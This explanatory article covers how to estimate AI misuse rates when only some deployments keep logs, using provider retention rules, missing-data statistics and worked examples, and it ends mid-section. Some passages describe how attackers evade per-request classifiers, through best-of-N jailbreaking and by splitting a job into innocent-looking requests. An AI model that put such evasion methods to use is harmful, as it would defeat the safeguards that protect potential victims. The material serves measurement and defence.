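# Estimating true rates of AI misuse when only some deployments keep logs

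## What a misuse rate is and how records come to be missing

A misuse rate is the share of an AI system's use that breaks its provider's rules. Companies that serve AI models mostly publish counts instead, such as the number of accounts banned, requests blocked or cases passed to the authorities. A count alone isn't enough to work out how much misuse there was. It usually comes without the total amount of use, and it includes a violation only if a check caught it, the provider kept the result and someone chose to publish it.

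Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported on its July 2026 transparency page that it had banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That was almost eight times the 1.45 million bans it reported for July to December 2025 (January 2026 edition). It had earlier reported 690,000 for January to June 2025 (August 2025 edition) and 1.1 million for July to December 2024 (February 2025 edition). Anthropic did not state its total number of accounts on the July 2026 page, so readers cannot tell whether the share of abusive accounts rose, fell or stayed the same.

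### What counts as misuse, and in what unit

Misuse is use of an AI system that breaks a stated usage policy. Anyone who reports a misuse rate has to name the policy, because policies differ and related terms have no settled meaning. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Their working definition is an event that caused harm or could have done so, which only partly overlaps with misuse. A user who asks for a phishing email and is refused has broken a policy against fraud without hurting anyone. Wei and Heim list the case of an AI system accidentally deleting all of a company's code, which is harmful even though nobody misused the system.

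The choice of policy matters for the Anthropic series too. In the two 2025 editions, the company gave breaches of its Usage Policy as the reason for bans. From January 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Someone banned for using Claude from an unsupported country may therefore be counted with someone banned for running a scam. The wider wording might explain some of the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million, but it cannot by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million, because it was already in place for the 1.45 million figure.

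The misuse rate also depends on whether a provider counts requests, conversations or accounts. Suppose that 1,000 accounts hold 20,000 conversations, and one account runs a scam through 400 conversations. The misuse rate is 0.1% by account and 2% by conversation. Both figures are correct, but comparing one provider's rate by account with another's rate by conversation would mislead readers.

Some misuse is also visible at only one level. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a guide to judging how likely malicious use of an AI system is, gives the example of influence operations. A single political post written by a model may look harmless, and an analyst often cannot call it malicious without knowing how the user distributed it. For that kind of misuse, the account is a better unit than the request.

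Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem, more severely. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched one such database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm in a US user or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025. Those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, each covered many people.

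Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that makes these choices explicit: among a stated group that has a stated opportunity for harm, how many countable events happen per stated period? Applied to misuse, one such question is "Among the conversations that a provider serves through its own app, how many break its policy on fraud per month?" The true rate is the number of these violations (the numerator) divided by the total number of conversations (the denominator). It includes every violation in the stated population, whether or not anyone recorded it.

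### Why a count cannot settle the matter

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a numerator cannot be interpreted without a denominator. If reports of AI harm double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be more willing to report harm, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Each explanation calls for a different policy, but the count alone is not enough to tell which of them apply.

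A small formula makes the point exact:

recorded cases = units of use × true rate × recording probability

The recording probability is the chance that a conversation leaves a record that an analyst can later count. This formula uses the probability for conversations that are misuse. With 10 million conversations, a true rate of 0.1% and a recording probability of 50%, the provider has 5,000 recorded cases. Doubling any one of the three factors raises that number to 10,000.

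The formula also shows the limit of Santoro's remedy. A provider that publishes its total traffic supplies the first factor, but the recorded count then gives only the product of the other two, the true rate and the share of cases recorded. Ten thousand recorded cases in 10 million conversations are consistent with a true rate of 0.1% if every case was recorded, 0.2% if half were, or 1% if a tenth were. Estimating the true rate therefore requires some information about the unrecorded cases as well as the total traffic.

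*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the same three factors for incidents in general, as does the paper by Mengesha and colleagues. The two papers share several authors, and Santoro advised a joint project on the same question, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups. But the argument is arithmetic and doesn't need independent confirmation.

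Self-driving cars come closest to having both missing pieces available. Companies that test them on Californian roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which also has figures for the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues could therefore test how well risk can be tracked without such data. They took 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports, and used statistical models to infer which phase the risk was in at each point, such as rare or rapidly expanding. They then compared the results with the mandatory reports. A later abstract of *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the failure must come from having only 75 incidents over 128 months. Experts who read the same data did recover boundaries between phases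 that the models missed, so the media reports held some information about the course of the risk that the models alone could not extract.

A lack of recorded cases needs the same caution. Abraham and colleagues call the first phase in their scheme "No Evidenced Occurrence" and take it to reflect what has been detected and reported. If a provider has no recorded cases for one of its products, there may have been no misuse, or the provider may not have kept records.

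### From one conversation to a published figure

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write messages for a romance scam and the model complies. The conversation has to pass through several steps inside the provider before it counts toward a public total, and it can drop out at any of them.

For a provider to record misuse, it has to run a check, which is any test it applies to its traffic to find misuse, such as an automatic classifier, a fixed rule or a human reading. A provider may not run the same checks on all its traffic. Goldstein and Sastry note that a company can monitor differently by application, by type of user or by period, for example more closely around an election. Anthropic says that it runs its checks for child sexual abuse material on its first-party services, the ones it operates itself. That statement does not cover customers who reach the same model through another company's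 cloud.

If the check runs, it still has to flag the conversation. A flag is a positive result from an automatic check, and what a check can flag depends on how it works. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known abuse images, so it cannot recognise a new image. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier designed to detect material nobody has catalogued yet produced another 2,018. Without that classifier, the published count would have been smaller even though users had uploaded the same files.

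The provider then has to store the result. Some deployments keep every conversation for a time, some keep only what a check has flagged, and under zero data retention (ZDR) the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing them. A classifier can therefore block the scam request without leaving a record, which makes the would-be victims safer but does not add the request to the misuse statistics.

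Next, someone has to decide whether the flag is right, because automatic checks also flag innocent people. Some errors still lead to bans. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. This is not the error rate for all bans, because many wrongly banned users may never appeal and some who do appeal will have earned their ban. A count of enforcement actions therefore includes some people who did nothing wrong, and it also leaves out everyone the checks missed.

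Finally, the provider decides which cases to count in each published total. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), for example, gives figures only for the Claude.ai features that fall within the scope of that law. A violation elsewhere in the business may be missing from these figures even if Anthropic has fully reviewed it and has it on file.

The losses compound across the five steps. If each step kept 80% of the real cases that reached it, the published figure would contain only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the misuse that took place, even though 80% would seem acceptable to the team in charge of each step.

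An analyst who knew the 33% could correct for the missing records by dividing by it only if records went missing at random, and they probably do not. Goldstein and Sastry warn that many malicious uses go undetected, and that the analysis will be biased if the undetected cases differ systematically from the detected ones. There is good reason to expect a difference, because a careful scammer words requests so that a classifier passes them, and may prefer a deployment that keeps no logs. The recorded cases then over-represent careless scammers. Goldstein and Sastry also observed in 2024 that no third party yet verified whether AI companies catch particular kinds of misuse, so outsiders had no measured value for even the second step.

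### Never checked, not recorded, not reported

These losses cover three different situations, and an analyst can do different things about each, though people often describe them all with one phrase, such as "misuse we don't see".

A conversation that nobody checked may still exist as a transcript, in which case the provider can run a check on it months later, or draw a sample and have people read it. If a check examined a conversation but left no record, the result is harder to recover, and impossible to recover if the transcript is also gone. For example, when a provider stores only flagged conversations, misuse that the check missed leaves no record, so it can't be distinguished from innocent use. Cases that the provider recorded but did not report are in principle the easiest to recover, since a regulator or auditor with access could count them.

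An episode at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell the first two situations apart. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in August 2026 that its safeguards against biological weapons misuse had not worked for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging. The article does not make clear which of the two situations this was. It says the classifiers did not run on this traffic, but it also quotes Anthropic's statement that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", which suggests that they did run.

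Anyone counting cases at the time could not have told the two apart, because both would have produced a zero. A later count was possible because the raw transcripts still existed. Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, review every message sent by a human in the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result for the other 133 million exchanges depends on how much misuse Claude Sonnet 5 would have missed, which The Next Web does not report.

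Anthropic's case reports on malicious actors illustrate the third situation. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones the company had identified. That selection makes sense for a report that aims to warn others, but it means that the number of cases doesn't indicate how common misuse is. The mix of cases, from cyber operations to weapons development, may also differ from the mix in the company's files.

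### A provider with three configurations

The provider in this example and all figures in the table are made up, because real providers do not publish enough to show all of this at once. The provider handles 100 million conversations a month under three deployment configurations. A deployment configuration is the set of technical settings and contract terms under which a customer uses the model, including the product, cloud, region, checks and data retention.

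| Configuration | Conversations per month | What leaves a record | True rate of misuse | True cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | Every conversation | 0.10% | 60,000 |
| B | 30 million | Flagged conversations only | 0.20% | 60,000 |
| C | 10 million | Nothing | 0.60% | 60,000 |
| All | 100 million | | 0.18% | 180,000 |

We know the true rates only because they are assumed in the example. C, the part missing from the provider's files, accounts for a tenth of the traffic and a third of the misuse.

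The provider uses the same automatic check throughout, and every later calculation depends on its detection rate and false-alarm rate. The detection rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of real misuse that the check flags, here 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent conversations that it flags, here 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Human reviewers then examine the flagged conversations. The example assumes that they always judge correctly, although real reviewers sometimes make mistakes.

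Innocent conversations outnumber misuse by about a thousand to one in A, so even a false-alarm rate of one in 2,000 produces many mistaken flags. The check flags 48,000 of the 60,000 real cases and 29,970 of the 59.94 million innocent conversations, so 38% of all flags in A are mistaken. A provider that published its raw flags for A would report 77,970 violations when only 60,000 took place, even though its check missed 12,000 of those.

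In B, the check also determines which conversations are recorded. A conversation that involves misuse has an 80% chance of being recorded, and an innocent one has a 0.05% chance. The check misses 12,000 cases of misuse in both A and B, but only A keeps records of them that a reader could find. In C, no conversation is recorded, and the count is the same whether or not the check ran.

A provider can locate gaps like these with an inventory of configurations and use a bias calculation to find how far they distort a reported rate. It can estimate the rate in A by sampling and human labelling, and can account for some of the unrecorded cases in B with multipliers and overlapping lists. No record exists for C, so the provider can only set bounds, which are the lowest and highest true rates that fit the data and the stated assumptions.

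## Listing what each deployment checks and keeps

A real provider has far more than three configurations. It may serve one model through its own app, its API (the interface that customers' software sends requests to) and several cloud platforms, with different retention settings in each. Before an analyst can correct a misuse count, someone has to list these routes and the records kept for each.

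### How to build the inventory

The inventory needs one row for every combination of settings that changes which records are kept. Billing data are a good starting point, because a company charges for use whether or not it keeps the content. In its developer documentation, OpenAI treats usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customers' content. A provider can therefore probably fill in the traffic volume even for a route on which it stores no prompts. Models that people run on their own hardware require other methods, because their use generates no bills.

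For each row, the analyst writes down:

1. the volume of traffic, in the unit of the intended rate;
2. which checks run, with their versions and thresholds;
3. what the provider stores (whole conversations, flagged ones, bare classifier results or nothing) and what triggers storage;
4. how long the record lasts;
5. who holds the record, who may read it and who receives the flags;
6. the dates between which all of this held.

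The entry "Customer X has ZDR" is usually too broad, because customers can often choose a retention setting for only part of their business. OpenAI lets them set retention for a whole organisation or a single project. Anthropic's setting applies to a workspace, and Microsoft's cloud setting applies to an Azure subscription. One bank can therefore appear in several rows.

The unit may also be unavailable in some rows. Anthropic lets its API customers choose whether to pass on an identifier for each of their users. If a company with 100,000 users doesn't pass these on, Anthropic sees only one customer and cannot calculate a misuse rate by user.

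The dates matter because rules can change within days. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had offered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for three days in June 2026 when Anthropic asked it to revoke access for all users. Anthropic cited a US export control directive. An inventory from 11 June would have been out of date by the 13th. Dated entries also let an analyst compare the same traffic before and after a change.

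### What OpenAI's API keeps

OpenAI's documentation, as of 6 November 2026, describes a default and five alternatives. By default, the company keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses, and metadata that OpenAI derives from them, such as classifier outputs.

This resembles configuration A of the invented provider, except that an analyst has only about a month to look for misuse that the checks missed. A team that draws a single sample at the end of each quarter would miss roughly the first two months. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have lost about ten of the eleven months of contractor transcripts that it later reviewed.

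The default also varies by endpoint, the address to which software sends a particular kind of request. OpenAI lists no data retention for abuse monitoring on audio transcription or translation. A scammer who used the API to transcribe calls with victims would therefore leave nothing in the abuse monitoring logs, even without a special arrangement with OpenAI.

Customers with OpenAI's approval can have their content left out of the logs through either Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention (ZDR). Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves the API's features unchanged, while ZDR also stops some endpoints from storing responses for the customer's later use. The two are nearly the same for counting misuse. Under both, OpenAI still scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review. The same customer may therefore leave a reviewable record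 for one usage policy and none for another, so the analyst has to fill in the inventory separately for each policy.

If the classifiers' outputs are kept under ZDR, even a bare list of flags would allow a count. OpenAI's documentation does not make clear whether they are. Both controls exclude "customer content", but the description of the logs mentions classifier outputs separately from customer content, which suggests the outputs may be kept. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also suggests this. It describes a new system that sends the company a signal naming the type of activity involved, and calls this "similar to our existing safety systems today".

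The documents most likely mean that OpenAI receives some flags from ZDR traffic, but neither specifies how long it keeps them. OpenAI's staff cannot check whether a flag was right because the company does not keep the conversation behind it. An analyst inside the company could ask for the number of flags per ZDR project, but that count would include false alarms.

OpenAI also reserves the right to replace ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring with Safety Retention or Private Retention for particular customers and models. Under Safety Retention, it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read it. Under Private Retention, it keeps content in encrypted logs that no person may read unless the law requires it. For at least two endpoints, it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests.

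The sample is more useful for estimating misuse than flagged content alone, as in configuration B, because a random sample of all requests can include misuse that the classifiers missed. However, the documentation doesn't give the sample's size or the rule for choosing it, and because people aren't allowed to read the sample, a second automatic system would have to find the misuse. OpenAI imposes Safety Retention where it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, so the customers under it are likely to have more misuse than others, and their rate would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

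Recording also varies by region. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data outside the United States must first get approval for one of these controls. This applies to all nine non-US regions on OpenAI's list, including Europe, India and Japan. The requirement depends on where the data are stored, so a German company that accepts American storage does not have to meet it. Even so, a misuse rate calculated from OpenAI's full logs probably gives too much weight to American customers.

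### The dispute over stored conversations

Anthropic had also offered ZDR to business customers, but made an exception for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models with special rules, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days by default, and the rule applies on every cloud that offers them. It also covers the later versions, Fable 5.1 (31 August) and Fable 5.2 (9 November). A company with ZDR could accept retention for the new models or stay with the older ones.

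Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule exists because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may consist of many small tasks that each resemble ordinary work.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker splits a job into 20 innocent-looking requests, and a classifier that checks each request separately has a 1% chance of flagging each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Even if the classifier flags one request, the provider sees a single flag that looks like a false alarm. A system that can check all 20 requests together is much more likely to recognise the job.

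Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a real case from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. OpenAI agrees with Anthropic on the basic point, and says that its existing checks for ZDR traffic judge each interaction on its own. The mechanism is plausible, but neither company's announcements include a figure for how much misuse can be caught only by looking across interactions, so the size of the effect is unknown, at least to outsiders.

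Many customers had strong reasons to object to retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September 2026, reports what the company heard from more than 100 of them, including large American banks. Some must follow rules on who may see legally privileged papers, non-public information or drug safety reports. An AI company that stores such material becomes another data vendor, so the customer has to notify its own clients and change its contracts. Anthropic says most of these customers understood the security case for retention, but many in regulated industries found it difficult to use the models on those terms.

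On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day rule with OpenAI's plan to keep zero data retention while still looking for patterns across interactions. Within two weeks, Anthropic had announced a plan similar to OpenAI's.

### Monitoring content that the provider's staff cannot read

Both plans let automatic systems examine stored conversations without giving the AI company's staff access to them. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the content of a ZDR deployment stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI's systems look for patterns across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. By 6 November, OpenAI's documentation listed Private Safety Processing among the available controls.

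With Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer can keep prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage. Automatic systems there analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. When they detect such signs, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves it and investigates.

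EFS was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so in the meantime the company let eligible customers use Fable under ZDR for internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still ran on this traffic, but the company had no stored history and so could not analyze activity across sessions. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec described EFS as a public beta available on Anthropic's platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models, still to come.

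A bank that adopted Fable in the summer of 2026 could have been under full retention at first, ZDR from September and EFS by December, while its staff did the same work throughout. A drop in recorded misuse in September would therefore be weak evidence that their behaviour had changed.

EFS customers can separately turn on customer-owned storage, customer-held encryption keys and fully automated review, so there are eight possible configurations. The inventory has to show which options each customer has turned on, because Anthropic's reviewers may still read flagged content from a customer without fully automated review.

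The two plans differ in what the AI company can count. OpenAI can count alerts by category and severity, although it can't check them. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer and doesn't mention a matching signal to Anthropic. Pogorelec reports that when customers use EFS through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stay in its environment. A total for EFS traffic might therefore require combining counts from many customers and two cloud companies.

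The customers would have better evidence, because their own staff can read the conversation behind an alert and decide whether it was misuse. But they might not want to share the result. A company that catches an employee trying to break into a database may handle it as a personnel matter, and Anthropic's description of EFS includes no requirement that the company tell anyone how many such cases it has confirmed.

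None of this affects consumer plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, and Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans before June. Analysts at either company can therefore probably inspect consumer traffic much more easily than business traffic.

### The same model through a cloud

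A customer can also use many of these models through a cloud company, which may have its own rules. Those rules can differ widely within a single product. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running models from several developers, has all three of the invented provider's configurations.

For the Fable models, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days (configuration A). The November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that for most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days (configuration B). For Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, AWS keeps nothing (configuration C). AWS's *Data retention* explains that a customer's setting determines only what retention the customer permits, while each model has its own requirement. If a project permits full retention and uses both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, AWS stores the Fable conversations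 but not the Opus ones.

An analyst who looked only at the customer's setting would therefore assume that records of the Opus traffic existed. Customers also set retention separately for each AWS region, and a region without a setting uses the model's default, so each row has to include both the model and the region.

The rules on Bedrock also changed three times in 2026. In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still described a fully automatic system that stored no prompts or outputs. AWS used classifier results to find recurring violations and said it might share anonymised figures with the models' developers. A deployment can therefore have a count of flags without storing any conversations.

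When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS said customers had to let it share their data with the model's developer, Anthropic, to use the model. By 23 November, AWS no longer shared content with developers. It kept the Fable traffic itself, and its own staff carried out the human review that Anthropic requires. By then, AWS had also added temporary zero data retention (ZDR) for eligible customers, which runs until 31 December 2026.

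These changes affect whether a case can be counted and who can count it. If an AWS reviewer confirms that a Bedrock customer used Fable for fraud, AWS holds the evidence. Anthropic's published totals would include the case only if AWS notified Anthropic. If it did, adding the two companies' counts together could count the case twice. The inventory should therefore list which organisation holds each record and whether it forwards cases to anyone else.

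The customer may have records too. According to AWS's developer guide, Bedrock can log the full request and response for every call in a customer's account and store them where the customer chooses, but this logging is off by default. A customer using Opus 4.8 may therefore have a complete record of traffic for which AWS has none, or there may be no record anywhere. Similarly, Bedrock Guardrails, a set of content filters that customers configure for their own applications, produces no events from filters that a customer never set up.

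The table lists these rules. It leaves out traffic volumes because the companies' documents do not give them for individual routes. "Fable" means Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| Route | Rule as of | Content kept | Who may read it or receives flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | 6 Nov 2026 | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days on most endpoints | OpenAI |
| OpenAI API, Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | 6 Nov 2026 | None in abuse logs, except suspected child abuse images | OpenAI probably receives a signal without content |
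| OpenAI API, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | 6 Nov 2026 | Content in storage that the customer controls | Customer receives full alerts; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| OpenAI API, Private Retention | 6 Nov 2026 | Flagged content and a sample of requests, encrypted | Automatic systems; people only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI API, Safety Retention | 6 Nov 2026 | Flagged content | OpenAI staff |
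| Fable from Anthropic, default | 24 Nov 2026 | All prompts and outputs, at least 30 days | Automatic systems; approved Anthropic reviewers in limited cases, such as flagged content |
| Fable from Anthropic, temporary ZDR | 24 Nov 2026 | None | Real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still run |
| Fable with EFS and customer-owned storage | 25 Nov 2026 | Prompts and outputs in the customer's cloud storage | Customer |
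| Fable on Amazon Bedrock, default | 23 Nov 2026 | All prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | AWS |
| Most OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | 4 Nov 2026 | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's automatic systems |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock | 23 Nov 2026 | None, unless the customer turns on its own logging | Customer, if it logs |

### Records that go missing for engineering reasons

The table shows what the companies intend to keep. The actual records may be less complete because of faults or choices engineers make to save money or computing time. Public documentation seldom includes these details, so the examples here use invented numbers.

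A deployment can save computing by running several checks in a fixed order and stopping at the first positive result, but this can distort the counts for individual policies. Suppose 1,000 requests break the policy on fraud and 1,000 break the policy on hacking, with 300 of them breaking both. If perfect checks run in that order, the files will show 1,000 cases of fraud and only 700 of hacking. If an engineer reverses the order, fraud appears to fall by 30%. The total stays at 1,700 either way. Stopping early also hides how often the checks agree, which an analyst needs to know to estimate how many violations they all missed.

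Some systems store only positive results, which loses the misuse that the check missed and makes periods hard to compare. If a provider lowers a classifier's threshold in July, the classifier will flag more traffic and the count will rise, but nobody can apply the new threshold to June because the scores of unflagged conversations are gone. Keeping every score would allow that comparison without keeping any prompts, although a score alone cannot show whether the classifier was right. The inventory should at least include the date of each change of threshold or model version.

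A provider may also store a sample of its traffic. If it keeps a random 1% of conversations, each one represents 100, so the analyst can multiply counts by 100. It makes sense to keep all flagged conversations too, but each of those represents only itself. Each record therefore needs a label showing why it was kept, because otherwise the analyst would count each flagged conversation as 100.

What the provider samples also matters. If it keeps a random 1% of single requests, the 20-step attack has only a 1.7% chance of leaving two or more requests on file. The provider can still estimate how many individual requests break a policy, but it will almost never see the whole attack. Sampling whole conversations helps if the attacker stays in one conversation, and sampling accounts also helps when the attacker spreads the steps over several conversations on one account.

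Finally, records can get lost. A service may drop telemetry, the measurements and log entries it sends to storage, when it is overloaded, when a program crashes or when someone changes a setting, as happened with Anthropic's contractor traffic. Comparing the logs with the bills can reveal such losses. If a provider charged for 10 million requests on a route that should log everything but has log entries for only 9.7 million, 3% are missing. The missing requests may not be typical. An automated attack that sends thousands of requests a minute could cause an overload in which some of its own entries are lost.

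The comparison with billing works only where every request should leave an entry. For routes that store only flags, the provider can send test requests that it knows break a policy and check whether they appear in the files. It should do this on every route and again after each change to the system. Such tests would have exposed a fault like the one in the contractor traffic within days, because the classifier would have blocked test requests that never appeared in the files.

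Such tests also give a first estimate of the recording probability. In configuration B, the check flags 80% of misuse. If the service loses 3% of its flags at random, the recording probability for misuse is 0.80 × 0.97, or about 78%. But if the test requests are cruder than those real offenders send, the classifier will catch a larger share of them and the estimate will be too high.

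## Working out how selective records distort a reported rate

An inventory shows an analyst which records are missing, but how far the gaps distort a misuse rate depends on why they are missing. For example, a provider that keeps 1% of its conversations may be able to publish a nearly exact rate, while one that keeps 60% may be wrong by almost half.

### Three types of missing data

Statisticians usually sort missing data into three types according to what determines whether a record exists. This follows work that Donald Rubin published in 1976.

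Data are missing completely at random when every conversation has the same chance of leaving a record, regardless of its content or route. The invented provider could achieve this by keeping a random 1% of its 100 million monthly conversations. If people labelled these million records correctly, they would find about 1,800 cases of misuse and estimate a rate close to the true 0.18%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.172% to 0.188%. Losing the other 99 million conversations makes the estimate slightly less precise but does not bias it.

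Data are "missing at random" when the chance that a conversation is recorded depends only on something the analyst knows, such as the configuration. Suppose the provider keeps a random half of the conversations in A, a tenth of those in B and a hundredth of those in C. Its files then hold 36,600 cases in 33.1 million conversations, a rate of 0.11%. This is too low because most of the kept conversations come from A, which has the lowest rate of misuse. The analyst can correct it by counting each record from A twice, each from B ten times and each from C 100 times. This gives 60,000 cases in each configuration and the correct total of 180,000.

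Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a conversation is recorded depends on whether it is misuse, even among conversations in the same known configuration. B's data are MNAR under the provider's actual rules because B stores only what the check flags. The check flags 80% of misuse but 0.05% of innocent use, so no single weight for B can be right for both.

Abusers who choose unlogged routes have the same effect if the analyst cannot see their choice. Suppose the inventory lists a route as fully logged, but customers can turn logging off for a single project, and scammers do so more often than other customers. The misuse rate in that route's remaining records will then be lower than the true rate.

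C shows why the analyst may not be able to correct the reported rate even after seeing which route each conversation took. No conversation in C leaves a record, so recording there depends only on the configuration, and the data technically meet the definition of missing at random. Weighting still fails because each record's weight is one divided by its recording probability, which is zero in C, and there are no records to weight.

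The analyst could apply A's rate to C, assuming that customers in both configurations behave alike. In the example, the analyst would then estimate 10,000 cases in C instead of 60,000. The assumption is least safe when abusers choose a configuration because it keeps no logs.

Analysts usually can't tell from the stored records alone which type of missing data they have, but they can test how much a given pattern matters by imposing it on complete data. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, did this with audits that choose between methods for making a predictive model fairer. Tomar hid race and sex labels from the methods, either completely at random or in a pattern where most groups kept their labels a quarter as often as the majority group. The audit's choice of method changed in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete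 labels and a different random seed changed the choice in 53.8%, so the missing labels mattered less than ordinary variation between runs.

Tomar kept the complete labels for scoring the methods, so that result does not mean that missing records are harmless for estimating misuse. A provider could still use the technique by taking the full logs from A, deleting everything the check did not flag, and comparing an estimate from the remainder with the rate in the full logs. This would measure how much B's storage rule distorts the estimated rate for traffic like A's, although B's customers may behave differently.

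### From the true rate to the rate among records

A short derivation gives the size of the distortion. Let p be the true rate, a the recording probability for misuse and b the recording probability for innocent use. Out of N conversations, Np are misuse, and Npa of these leave a record. The other N(1 − p) are innocent, and N(1 − p)b of these leave a record. Dividing the recorded misuse by all records gives:

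share of misuse among records = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

N cancels out, so the amount of traffic has no effect on the bias. If a and b are equal, the share among records equals the true rate, however few records there are. The formula is simpler in odds, which compare the number of cases with the number of non-cases:

odds of misuse among records = true odds × (a ÷ b)

In B, the ratio a ÷ b is 0.80 ÷ 0.0005, or 1,600. Multiplying the true odds of 2 to 998 by this ratio gives odds of about 3.2 to 1 among records. Misuse therefore makes up 76% of the stored conversations in B but 0.2% of its traffic.

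An analyst who knows the ratio can reverse the calculation, but an error in the ratio will make the estimate wrong too. Suppose the analyst thinks the false-alarm rate in B is 0.10% when it is 0.05%. The analyst then uses a ratio of 800 instead of 1,600 and estimates a rate of 0.40%, twice the true rate.

Distortions can also cancel out across a whole provider. Human reviewers confirm 48,000 flagged cases in A, 48,000 in B and none in C. Dividing the total of 96,000 by all 100 million conversations gives 0.096%, little more than half the true rate. This figure leaves out 24,000 cases that the check missed in A and B, and all 60,000 in C.

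A second analyst might object that reviewers could not have found misuse in conversations that nobody stored, and divide by the 60.06 million stored conversations instead. This gives 0.16%, which is much closer to the true 0.18%, but only by luck. B supplies half of the confirmed cases and only about 0.1% of the stored conversations, which pushes the rate up, while the absence of C pushes it down. If the true rate in C were 0.10%, the overall rate would be 0.13%, but the provider's files would be the same and the second analyst would still report 0.16%.

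An estimate that is accurate by luck also stops being accurate when customers change configuration. Suppose half of A's traffic moves to C and everyone behaves as before. A change in retention terms could cause such a move, as when Anthropic temporarily allowed eligible customers to use Fable under ZDR.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Confirmed cases | 96,000 | 72,000 |
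| Confirmed cases as a share of all traffic | 0.096% | 0.072% |
| Confirmed cases as a share of stored conversations | 0.16% | 0.24% |

Confirmed cases fall by 25% because the 24,000 cases that reviewers used to confirm in that half of A no longer leave a record. The first analyst would report that misuse had fallen by 25%, and the second that it had risen by 50%.

### Why 60 million records can be worth 2,800

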